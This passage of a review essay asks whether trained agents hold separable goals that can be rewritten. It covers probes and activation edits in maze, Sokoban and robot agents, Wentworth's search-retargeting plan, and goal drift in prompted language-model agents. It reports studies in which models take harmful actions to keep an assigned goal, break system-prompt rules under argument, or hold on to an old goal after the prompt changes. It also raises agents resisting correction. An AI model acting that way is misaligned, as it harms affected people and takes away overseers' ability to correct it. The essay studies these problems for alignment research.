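Lippl and Stachenfeld cite work by Schug and colleagues (2024), among others, showing that constraining how a network combines its components can guarantee both specialized modules and generalization. One such constraint allows the network only to add its components together, which severely limits what it can learn. Without constraints, the modules in networks designed to have them often don't specialize.

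Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, gives a condition meant to be necessary and sufficient for compositional generalization. The network's computation must follow the same steps as the task, and each intermediate result must keep every distinction the task needs and no others. Li's example has three bits and the answer (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ x₃, where ⊕ is 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. Training covers six of the eight inputs. An undivided network fitted those six but got the other two wrong in all 25 runs. Another network, which computed an intermediate value from x₁ and x₂ before it received x₃, got every input right. Its training added noise and penalized large activity to remove needless distinctions.

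The "sufficient" half of the theorem gives a designer a way to obtain generalization. The "necessary" half, which goes from generalization to modules, rests on an assumption. Li assumes that if a network provably generalizes, each of its components has already received all its test inputs during training, "or an equivalent condition holds". Li gives linear models as one example of an equivalent condition, so an undivided network like the one in the robot example can qualify. The proof also uses the network's own computation as the reference for the task's steps. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a network that generalizes has the modules a person would expect.

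A designer who doesn't know the right division may be able to let training find it. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks to compute four independent functions, each of a different input. They added a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = sum over units of (activity)² × (sum of squared outgoing weights)

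The wiring separated into four channels with this penalty but stayed mixed with an ordinary penalty on the weights. A mixed network can give the same answers because the effects of irrelevant inputs cancel out, but noise inside the network disrupts this cancellation. The networks trained with the first penalty were therefore more robust to noise, provided they had enough training data. The data needed for the channels to appear grew exponentially with the number of functions.

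The evidence for better generalization to new combinations comes from a different experiment, on networks built with separate channels. The networks learned a bell-shaped function of two inputs from examples where both inputs had the same sign. The network with separate channels usually got the function right for opposite signs too, while a fully connected network did much worse on them. This supports inferring behavior from structure, but it doesn't show that the penalty itself improves generalization.

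### How much a test result should count

Success on a compositional test is stronger evidence of modules when networks without them would succeed less often. Such networks may often succeed at sums and at sorting by an instructed feature, so success there is weak evidence. Success at matching unseen pairs or at Li's three-bit task is stronger evidence, because simple alternatives fail there. Even then, the evidence favors a division into the pieces the test recombined, such as verb and noun or "weaker" and "first sense". A network could have a module for each word of its instruction and still keep a separate map for every goal.

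Failure to generalize is weaker evidence, because networks with the right modules also fail. When Li kept the correct wiring but removed the noise and the activity penalty, the network got every test case wrong. It also got every test case wrong when Li kept the noise and the penalty but dropped two of the six training examples. In the bell-curve experiment, two or three of every 20 networks with separate channels learned a different function that fitted the training data equally well. Lepori and colleagues point out that a system with perfectly separate representations of shape and color could still call a blue circle red if it assigned blue a very low probability.

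Suppose a network seems equally likely to have modules or not, and networks with modules pass a hard test 30% of the time while others pass 10% of the time. A pass would raise the probability of modules from 50% to 75%, but a failure would lower it only to about 44%. Failure would be much stronger evidence against modules if networks with modules almost always passed, but that is hard to establish for a large trained network, where other influences can hide a working part. For example, the robot model π0.5 usually sent its arm to an object's old place, although it had a pathway that could find the object in its new one.

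## Finding and changing goals inside trained agents

Researchers had to block parts of π0.5's network and watch what the arm did to discover that the model could locate a moved object. Others have looked for the goal inside trained agents and tried to change it there, without retraining the agent or altering its inputs. If such an edit worked as well as writing a new cell into the four-rooms planner's register, it would be the most direct evidence of a separable goal.

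### Reading a quantity and changing it

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some quantity from a network's internal activity. To look for the goal in a four-rooms network, one could record its activity on many runs, label each recording with the goal, and train a probe on some of the recordings. If the probe predicts the right goal for the rest, the activity contains that information. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes a weighted sum of the activity g for each possible answer k, using weights w_k, and predicts the answer with the highest sum.

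A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information. The goal is one of the inputs, so traces of it may persist in the activity even if nothing later depends on them. The probe may also detect something that merely accompanies the goal, or compute the answer itself from other information. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found that a linear probe could identify which kind of instruction five VLAs had received, such as a correct or a blank one, with over 99% accuracy, but the instruction often made little difference to the robot's behavior. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials.

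An intervention changes the agent's internal activity while keeping its inputs the same. A researcher may overwrite a few numbers, add a list of numbers (a steering vector), or copy in activity from a different run (activation patching). If the agent's behavior changes as predicted, the altered activity must affect that behavior. Large changes of any kind can disrupt a network, so a good experiment also tries random changes of the same size.

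### Three tests for an edited goal

Writing a new cell into the planner's register has three properties that we can look for in other agents:

- The edit works from every starting state. The planner walks to the new cell from any of the 104 cells.
- The edit leaves other knowledge intact. The planner still has its map, including any doorway it has marked as closed.
- The edit matches a change of the goal input. The planner behaves just as it would if a user had asked for the new cell.

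The big lookup table would pass the first and third tests, because overwriting the number that selects its column has the same effect as asking for a different goal. It would fail the second if somebody had corrected only one column for a closed doorway, so an experimenter must change the world as well as the goal to detect that failure.

### Editing the cheese in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network with 3.5 million weights, one of several trained in Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments. In its training mazes, the cheese was always in the top right five-by-five squares. In about 5,000 new mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the top right corner, it reached the cheese 71% of the time. Three distances predicted its choice with 82% accuracy. One was the straight-line distance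 from the point of choice to the cheese, which helped predict the choice even after accounting for the number of steps to the cheese, although the agent can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues.

About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. When the researchers moved the cheese, the high values in 11 of these channels moved with it.

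To check whether the network used these channels, they replaced the channels' activity with activity from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision point changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze. It changed in 11% when the cheese was in the same place, so the channels also carry some information that is not about the cheese. The effects were small when averaged over all squares. Activity from a maze with the cheese in a random place changed move probabilities by 1.26%, compared with 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%, so the cheese's position made no clear difference there.

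They then set a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 in that layer, to a high value at a square of their choice. The agent often walked to that region and ignored the real cheese. To measure this over whole mazes, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and calculated

P = (π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … × π(a_t | s_t))^(1/t)

The measure is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the agent gives to each correct move along the path to the target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, it averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. The chance of reaching the target can be quite different from these per-step figures. An agent with a steady 0.695 per step would follow a ten-step path exactly only about 3% of the time, though it might still arrive by a less direct route.

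Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network contains other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they did not find.

The edits were also less effective for targets farther from the path to the top right corner, though they helped at every distance. The agent always started in the bottom left, so these results show how the edit's effect depends on the target but give little evidence about how it depends on the starting state. The agent still found its way through the corridors to many of the target squares, so it could use at least some of its knowledge of the walls.

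The channels may not contain a goal at all. They track where the cheese is, and an agent that wants cheese but has a false belief about its location would behave just like an agent with a new destination. Another of their experiments supports this reading. They took the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese and subtracted it while the agent ran. This often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, but adding the difference did not make the agent seek the cheese more. The subtraction worked in another maze only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The edit therefore seems to change the agent's knowledge of the world, which changing a separable goal would not affect.

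Agents that receive their goal as an input may offer a cleaner case. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), the agent heads for the nearest region whose internal representation resembles that of the goal, even when a shorter path leads directly to the goal. In preliminary experiments, the researchers manipulated these representations to keep the agent out of certain regions, and it found other paths to its goal. These edits changed the agent's route without changing its goal.

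### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets and cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without being given an explicit world model. The boards had 8 by 8 squares and four boxes, and each layer of the network kept 32 numbers for every square.

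The researchers trained linear probes on the 32 numbers for a single square. One probe predicted the direction, if any, in which the agent would next push a box off that square. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Both did far better than probes that received only the board. Across a whole board, the predicted pushes usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait before its first move.

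To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activity at squares on the short route, and the weights for the desired direction at the start of the long one:

g′ = g + w_k

An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each type, with random vectors of similar size for comparison.

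| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The agent therefore uses the plans, and it kept its other skills after the edit, since it still got every box onto a target. But the edit changed its route, not its goal. The goal in Sokoban is always to put every box on a target, and the targets are visible on the board. The agent has no goal input that an edit could match, and neither probe was designed to find a goal separate from the plan.

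Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, came closer to one. They studied another network of the same design and could read its plan from individual channels, without probes. Wiping the stored activity of the 59 channels that hold planned paths lowered the share of levels solved by 58%, while wiping 37 other channels lowered it by 11%. Editing the channels for the agent's own path changed its next move as intended 53% of the time, compared with 21% for edits based on a probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

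Another eight channels mostly mark where the targets are. The network starts paths at the boxes and targets, and a fixed set of weights extends them one square at a time and stops them at obstacles. The weights therefore encode part of how moves work, while the network's activity encodes where the targets are. This somewhat resembles the planner's separation of goal and map. But the main interventions changed planned moves, not the target channels, so they don't show that the network would push a box to a false target.

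Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is an example of what Hubinger and colleagues call a learned optimizer. They point out that its internal values differ slightly from its training reward. Training penalized every step, but the network doesn't record path length and picks whichever path connects to a target first. The researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two paths. The evidence for an internal search is strong, but Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires an explicitly represented objective, and "put boxes on targets" seems to be built into the weights that start the paths. If so, replacing it with a different kind of goal would also mean changing the search.

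### A language model in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues combined probes with their behavioral tests of GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that picked up useless keys. The model chose the best move every time on open grids, but only 67% of the time on the most crowded grids. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. The researchers suggest that it picks up useless keys because keys often mean progress in the games in its training data.

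Their probe received the model's activity and the coordinates of a cell, and predicted what was in the cell. On 11 by 11 grids, a small neural network was right for 76% of cells and a linear probe for 39%. The neural network recognized the goal cell in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on grid size, but also labeled neighboring cells as the goal. Its best single guess at the goal's location was, on average, less than two steps off, even on the largest grids. Overall accuracy in decoding the map fell from 75% to 60% after the model had written out its reasoning.

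Another decoder predicted the model's next ten moves at once. From activity recorded after the reasoning, it got the first move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It got all of the first five moves right at most 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. So the activity contains the next move and a rough outline of the moves after it.

Arghal and colleagues asked whether the model's mistakes made sense given its own map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on the decoded map. They take this as a sign that many failures come from a poor map rather than the lack of a goal. However, the real grid accounted for more of the model's moves (about 87%) than the decoded map (82.5%), so the decoded map is at best an imperfect copy of the information that guides the model.

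They conclude that behavior alone cannot settle which goal an agent has, partly because an agent with a different goal may still do what its designers want whenever that serves its own goal. Their interventions showed that probes don't settle it either. On small grids, they moved either the agent or the goal so that a different move became correct, then copied activity from one version into the other. Replacing the activity in any one of three layers never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the symbols for the altered cells. Replacing it in every layer at once, either at the symbols for the grid or just before the answer, did change the move.

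The edit that worked overwrote every layer at the grid's symbols. This is close to giving the model a different grid, so the edit was almost guaranteed to match a change of input. The researchers found no smaller state that they could rewrite to move the goal. They tested only three layers individually, so the goal may be stored in a combination of layers that they didn't try.

### Steering robot models

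Most edits to robot models so far have changed how the robot moves rather than what it is trying to do. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used the fact that each neuron in certain layers adds a fixed list of numbers to the network's activity, making certain words more likely. They chose neurons whose words related to speed or height and held them at a fixed value. In simulation, doing this to the "fast" neurons made the arm of the robot model OpenVLA move 28% farther on average than doing it to the "slow" ones.

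On a real robot arm running π0-FAST, the "low" edit produced the lowest paths, and the "slow" edit produced the smallest predicted movements. The "high" and "fast" edits had about the same effect as no edit. Adding a word such as "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than the corresponding edit, so the edits did not simply reproduce the effect of changing the input. In the speed test, the robot carried out only its unedited movements, so the test can't show whether it would have completed the task with the edit. Häon and colleagues also warn that neurons associated with "up" in one setting may act differently in another, which is a problem for any edit meant to work from every starting state.

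A single neuron often mixes several quantities, so researchers also use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activity as a longer list of features, with only a few active at a time. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that researchers can check whether the robot uses a feature by fixing it at a large value while the model runs. Grant and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Swann and colleagues in which such features influenced which object π0.5 chose when its instruction was blank, but they object that steering one feature can't distinguish going to an object from going to where that object was in training, since the two always occurred together.

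Two other papers don't test for a replaceable goal either. *RoboIRS* (2026) describes edits meant to improve π0.5's success at the task it has already been given. Its evaluation leaves out changed instructions because π0.5 either almost always failed or almost always succeeded on them. In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026), a second policy learns to choose a new edit at every moment because the useful edit depends on the current state of the robots and their surroundings, whereas a single new value in a planner's register works in every state.

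Grant and colleagues tried to replace a whole task by recording π0.5's activity during one task and copying it into the last two layers of the action expert, at every step, while the robot faced a different scene with a different instruction. Over 1,968 episodes, the arm followed the recorded path 99.6% of the time and completed the task it had been given only 2.6% of the time. On a real arm, the copied activity made the robot do the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. When the researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimeters, the arm went to the recorded place in all 50 trials, closing on empty air or the wrong block, whereas the unedited policy went to the object.

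They conclude that the network stores movements tied to fixed positions. But the model computes its movements from the last layer, so copying activity into that layer at every step is close to playing back a recording. A recording would miss the moved object no matter how the network normally finds it. The experiment therefore shows that this activity does not contain a reusable goal, but an earlier part of the network might still contain one.

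Edits to the vision-language part are more promising. Grant and colleagues gave π0.5 a blank instruction and copied in the vision-language activity from a run with the correct instruction. In LIBERO's Goal suite, where all the tasks share one scene, success rose from 6% to 80%, compared with 90% with the instruction given normally. Editing only the activity at the positions of the instruction's words restored the choice of task in four of the five models, while random edits and edits from the wrong task did not. The exception was OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate vision-language part.

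This edit comes closer than the other robot edits to matching a change of the goal input, and the arm keeps its skill. But an edit at the words of the instruction may do little more than supply the instruction again. Blocking the two pathways in π0.5 showed that the instruction can guide the arm both to the object and to the object's old place, and the edit may restore both effects. An experimenter could test this by making the same edit and then moving the object.

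## Plans to align agents by editing their goals

Developers may want to change an agent's goal because they specified it badly, because the agent generalized it in a way they didn't intend, or because they changed their minds. One plan is to find the goal inside the agent and rewrite it. Another is to train the agent to pursue whatever goal it receives as input, so that developers can change the goal without editing the agent's internals.

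### Retargeting the search

John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, calls his plan "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes that the agent has an internal concept of whatever its designers want it to aim for, such as human values, the user's intentions, or corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction). It also assumes that training has produced a general-purpose search inside the agent, a process that can take any of a wide range of goals and return a plan for achieving it.

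The plan then has three steps:

1. Find the agent's internal concept of the intended target.
2. Find the search process.
3. Set the search's input to that concept, or rewire the search so that it points there.

All three steps are trivial for the four-rooms planner because its programmer knows which register contains the goal and how the planner represents cells. In a trained network, the first two are unsolved research problems.

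The first assumption relies on what Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis, that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same high-level concepts (*Alignment Targets and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, 2023). The second comes from the argument by Hubinger and colleagues that training favors compact policies, and that a search is a compact way to handle many situations. In a follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), Wentworth adds that planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle involves planning a drive to Sacramento. A search that works by solving smaller problems has to accept different goals, so training should favor one that can be retargeted.

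If the plan worked, it would eliminate the inner alignment problem, which is how to make the agent's actual goal match the intended one. Someone would still have to choose the right goal. Wentworth expects researchers to have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, so that the agent does not become misaligned before they retarget it. He doubts that the plan is safe enough for a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be catastrophic. But he thinks that if either assumption failed, many other plans would also be undermined, and the agent might be less dangerous in the first place.

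### Relying on the goal input

A weaker plan needs no access to the agent's internals. Developers train the agent to have one standing aim, following its authorized users' instructions, and they change what it does by changing the instructions. Several contributors to LessWrong argue for this plan because they think it is easier to model what one person wants now than the long-term values of humanity. The agent can also check its plan with the user before acting. If someone asked it to cure cancer and its plan would kill everybody, the user could reject the plan. If the first instruction is a mistake, the user can give another.

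This plan depends on being able to replace the instruction, but the standing aim stays fixed. If training produced a slightly different aim, such as "follow instructions unless they conflict with something else I learned to value", no new instruction would correct it. Supporters also acknowledge that an agent pursuing a wrong goal hard enough might prevent people from correcting it.

### What retasking adds to each assumption

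Wentworth himself uses retasking as evidence that people contain a search process that can be given new goals. He describes someone who, in one job, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipped books internationally by Christmas, and dealt with neighbors' complaints about a party. Most of the tasks came up only once, but the person still did them decently.

This seems reasonable for people, whose tasks vary enormously, but less so for the agents in earlier sections. An agent with a separate routine for each trained goal would usually fail on new goals, so success on them is evidence of a reusable competence. But that competence need not be a search, since a forward-backward agent can pursue a new reward function without comparing plans. Wentworth's third step might still work on such an agent, because someone can set its input z, but the agent would perform the new task only as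 well as its networks had learned to handle it.

For the first assumption, retasking shows that an agent can connect a description to behavior, but not that it has the concept a person would expect. The robot model π0 responded to the word "juice" by moving its arm to where the juice used to be, and an agent trained on six objects learned "not box" as a name for the other five. Concepts such as "what the user intends" are much harder to test, because there is no physical object to check the agent's behavior against.

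An agent that can be retasked may still be steered by things other than its stated goal. For example, one language model followed its route to the goal but stopped to collect useless keys. Success with a new input also doesn't show that editing the goal inside the agent would work equally well, because the agent may use its instruction at many points in its computation, and an edit might reach only some of them.

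### The objection from heuristics

In a reply to Wentworth's post, Rohin Shah doubted the second assumption because a network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and then its choice would depend mostly on the heuristics that select which plans to compare. These would have been tuned to the old goal, so anyone who changed the goal would have to change the heuristics too.

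Correctly editing an agent's goal can have no effect on where the agent goes. Suppose a four-rooms agent looks three moves ahead. If it can reach the goal in its register within three moves, it goes there. Otherwise, it moves toward the cell with the highest stored value, and it learned those values while pursuing the northeast center. Someone then changes the register to the southeast center. Starting from the northwest center, the agent still walks to the northeast center and stops there, six moves from its new goal, because the new goal never comes within three moves.

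Wentworth replied that agents can generate heuristics by relaxing a problem, which means ignoring some of its constraints. Someone who ignores the walls of a maze can calculate the straight-line distance to any destination and use it as a guide. In his follow-up, he argued that heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, a busy person planning a shopping trip starts by looking for a free slot in the calendar, and the same habit works for a vacation or a workout. He also pointed out that a search calls itself on smaller problems, and that only the "outermost call", which takes the overall goal, would need to change.

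Shah accepted that a network could be built this way and that retargeting might then work, but he still expected real systems to be more specialized, with search playing a smaller role. Another commenter said that the chess engine Stockfish could search for moves that keep as many pawns as possible, but its rules for judging positions and its tables of solved endgames would be little help because they are about winning. Others replied that such specialized systems wouldn't be general enough to pose the greatest risks, and that a retargeted agent could be good enough even if it was inefficient. The second point depends on whether the agent has to compete with agents that haven't been retargeted.

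The evidence on learned values supports both sides, because the learned heuristics carried over to new goals only in part. Much of what Schaul and colleagues' value network learned about one goal applied to neighboring goals, as Wentworth would expect, but the network did poorly in a room that had contained no training goals. Successor features can also fail when a new goal requires a route that none of the old policies took.

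*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025), a blog post, tests this more directly on a network with about 5 million weights. The agent had trained for a billion steps on Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The researcher trained linear probes to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes did no better than probes given only the agent's observations, and adding their vectors to the agent's activations did not redirect the agent.

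The researcher then trained copies of the agent for 50 million more steps with altered rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, while penalizing changes to the weights. The original agent matched each retrained copy at its new task after receiving only the 500 to 50,000 weights that had changed most in that copy. At most 1% of the weights therefore had to change, and the rest, including any used for moving and fighting, could stay the same.

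This is encouraging for separability, but each goal needed its own set of weights from further training. The sets for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons overlapped considerably, and different training runs on the same goal changed many of the same weights. When the researcher copied in the weights for two goals at once, the agent usually pursued both. The researcher interprets these weights as strengthening reflexes tied to particular goals, and found no general search that could be given any goal. The original game had also rewarded all but two of the tasks, so the agent already had some practice at most of them.

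*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) proposes that engineers write the search themselves instead of relying on a learned one. They would point it at a person's values as represented in a learned world model, and train heuristics to predict its output. If the goal changed, the search could still give correct answers, though slowly, while training updated the heuristics. The post acknowledges that nobody knows how to find a person's values in a world model, that the heuristics might develop goals of their own, and that a system with separately trained parts might be less capable than one trained as a whole.

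### When a prompt sets the goal

Language-model agents already work the way the weaker plan requires. A developer writes a goal in the system prompt, the text a model receives before any user messages, and the same weights can manage a portfolio or write software depending on that goal.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that prompting can't fully replace a model's goals. Language models learn from human writing, which contains facts and values together, so the values influence every answer, whatever the prompt. The paper claims there is zero chance that a model asked to maximize paperclip production would respond with a plan that horrified people. That is too strong, since models do take harmful actions for assigned goals in some tests, but experiments support the weaker claim that trained values compete with the prompt.

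In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a series of 12 requests in random order, with a rule in the system prompt that favored one value over another. One rule told the agent to save time by not rechecking login credentials before sensitive operations, while comments in the code argued against the rule. Over ten runs, GPT-5 mini went from never breaking this rule to always breaking it by the ninth request. When the rule instead favored security and the comments favored speed, the model rarely broke it. When told to export user records without anonymizing them, GPT-5 mini always complied if the code had no comments opposing the rule, but broke the rule almost every time if it did.

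Some of the comments claimed that auditors or lawyers had forbidden what the rule required, so an agent that gave in may have concluded that its instructions were out of date. That is partly a question of whom to obey, but it doesn't explain why arguments for security worked so much better than arguments against it. The direction also depended on the model, with Grok Code Fast 1 tending to abandon privacy rather than defend it.

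Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, measured such a conflict more precisely in Qwen2.5-32B. Each test paired a goal with a harmful action, and the model could either take the action or lose the goal. They first had the model compare goals two at a time, and harms two at a time, and fitted a scale to each set of answers. The scales agreed with 99% of the comparisons between goals and 98% of those between harms. They then modeled how strongly the model preferred the harmful action as roughly

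preference for harm ≈ a + b · (importance of goal) − c · (severity of harm)

This explained over half the variation in conflicts held out from the fit. The prompt can therefore set the goal, but how much the goal counts against a harm depends on a scale the model learned in training. This is partly good for safety, because a replaceable goal that overrode everything else would also override the model's aversion to harm.

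*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) found that in simulated nuclear crises, GPT-5.2 put avoiding escalation above winning until defeat looked certain. The paper suggests that training on human feedback was the cause, though it did not test this.

### Goals that wear away

An agent may also start with the right goal and lose it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues describe this in their *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift, the tendency to depart from an assigned goal over time. They had language models manage a simulated fund with the goal of either maximizing profit or minimizing carbon emissions. The models then received news articles and emails that favored the other goal but did not order a change. The drift score is the drop in the share of the budget spent on stocks matching the assigned goal, compared with a run without this pressure. When the goal was stated plainly, four models scored from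 0.51 to 0.93 with the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 with the emissions goal. Telling the models that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

Newer models resist this pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the profit version for 30 steps on models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and only the older GPT-4o mini drifted noticeably. This result also counts against the idea that trained values always steer a prompted goal. When the newer models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal in the prompt.

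Their most relevant test resembles a revaluation test. After a model had maximized profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to ask for minimal emissions, without marking the change in the conversation. Over the next ten steps, the GPT and Gemini models reliably adopted the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old one. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it answers usually switched. The weights and the new prompt were comparable in every case, so the record of their own earlier actions held some models back. That record works as a second goal input, and a developer who rewrites only the prompt leaves it in place.

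In another version, agents had instructions to pursue one goal until a threshold was reached, then switch to another. When newer models took over from GPT-4o mini ten steps after the end of a 32-step first phase, most identified the current goal and put new money into the right stocks, but they didn't sell the old ones, despite instructions to use the whole budget. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten steps. Results were better in a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to sort a queue of patients.

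A simpler problem is that agents can lose instructions during long tasks. When an agent's history no longer fits in its context window (the text it can take in at once), the software around it replaces the history with a summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compared five ways of doing this with three models on three long tasks. For the two models with the largest windows, how often the software summarized made no measurable difference. But in those tasks the objective never changes and the work stays on disk, so agents can recover most of what a summary omits. They can't recover a constraint that appeared only in the lost text. An agent that broke such a constraint would seem to have a different goal, even though it had only lost an instruction.

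An agent can also pursue a subgoal at the expense of its overall task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an answer-checking agent that rejects answers that already satisfy the overall task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of long-running agents, distinguishes this shift in objective from a buildup of ordinary mistakes. The two are hard to tell apart by success rate alone.

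### Changing the input, the activity or the weights

Each way of changing a goal leaves different things untouched.

| What changes | What it can leave untouched | What may go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The goal input | Every weight, so all skills and stored knowledge | Trained values and the agent's own history still pull toward other goals |
| Internal activity | The weights and the visible instruction | The edit may miss some routes, change a belief instead of a goal, or need repeating at every step |
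| The weights | The inputs and most of the network, if the change is small | Skills may suffer, and parts of the old goal may remain |

Changing the input is the least likely to damage the agent's knowledge and the easiest to reverse, but it works only to the extent that the agent already treats its input as its goal. Editing activity could in principle overcome a trained disposition that a prompt can't, but so far its clearest successes have changed an agent's route or its information about the world. In the maze network, for example, changing an activation seemed to change where the agent took the cheese to be. Changing weights has redirected the Craftax agent more thoroughly than editing its activity did, but it required training for each goal. It may also leave remnants of earlier goals, like the preferences for a first target that survived training on a second in Brown and Young's mazes.

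### Tests for a replaceable goal

An agent that passed the following tests would have a good claim to a replaceable goal, at least over the range of goals and situations that the tests covered:

- It pursues a new goal that conflicts with its trained preferences about as competently as one that agrees with them. The experimenter should use harmless conflicts, since refusing to do harm is a reason to keep some goals out of reach.
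- It switches when the goal changes partway through a task, even if its history is full of actions toward the old goal, and it undoes earlier work that now gets in the way.
- It keeps what it has learned about the world, such as a closed doorway that it found while pursuing the first goal.
- It goes on pursuing the new goal over a long task, after summaries of its history and under pressure from other text.
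- It does nothing in particular when the goal is blank.
- It lets people replace the goal when it has an opportunity to stop them. Jaipersaud and Creager found that low rates of harmful action in their simulated environments came mostly from runs in which the model never reached the decision, so the experimenter has to count those runs separately from runs in which it accepted the loss.
- An internal edit has the same effects as a new input in all of these tests. The instruction-following plan can do without this one, but retargeting the search depends on it.
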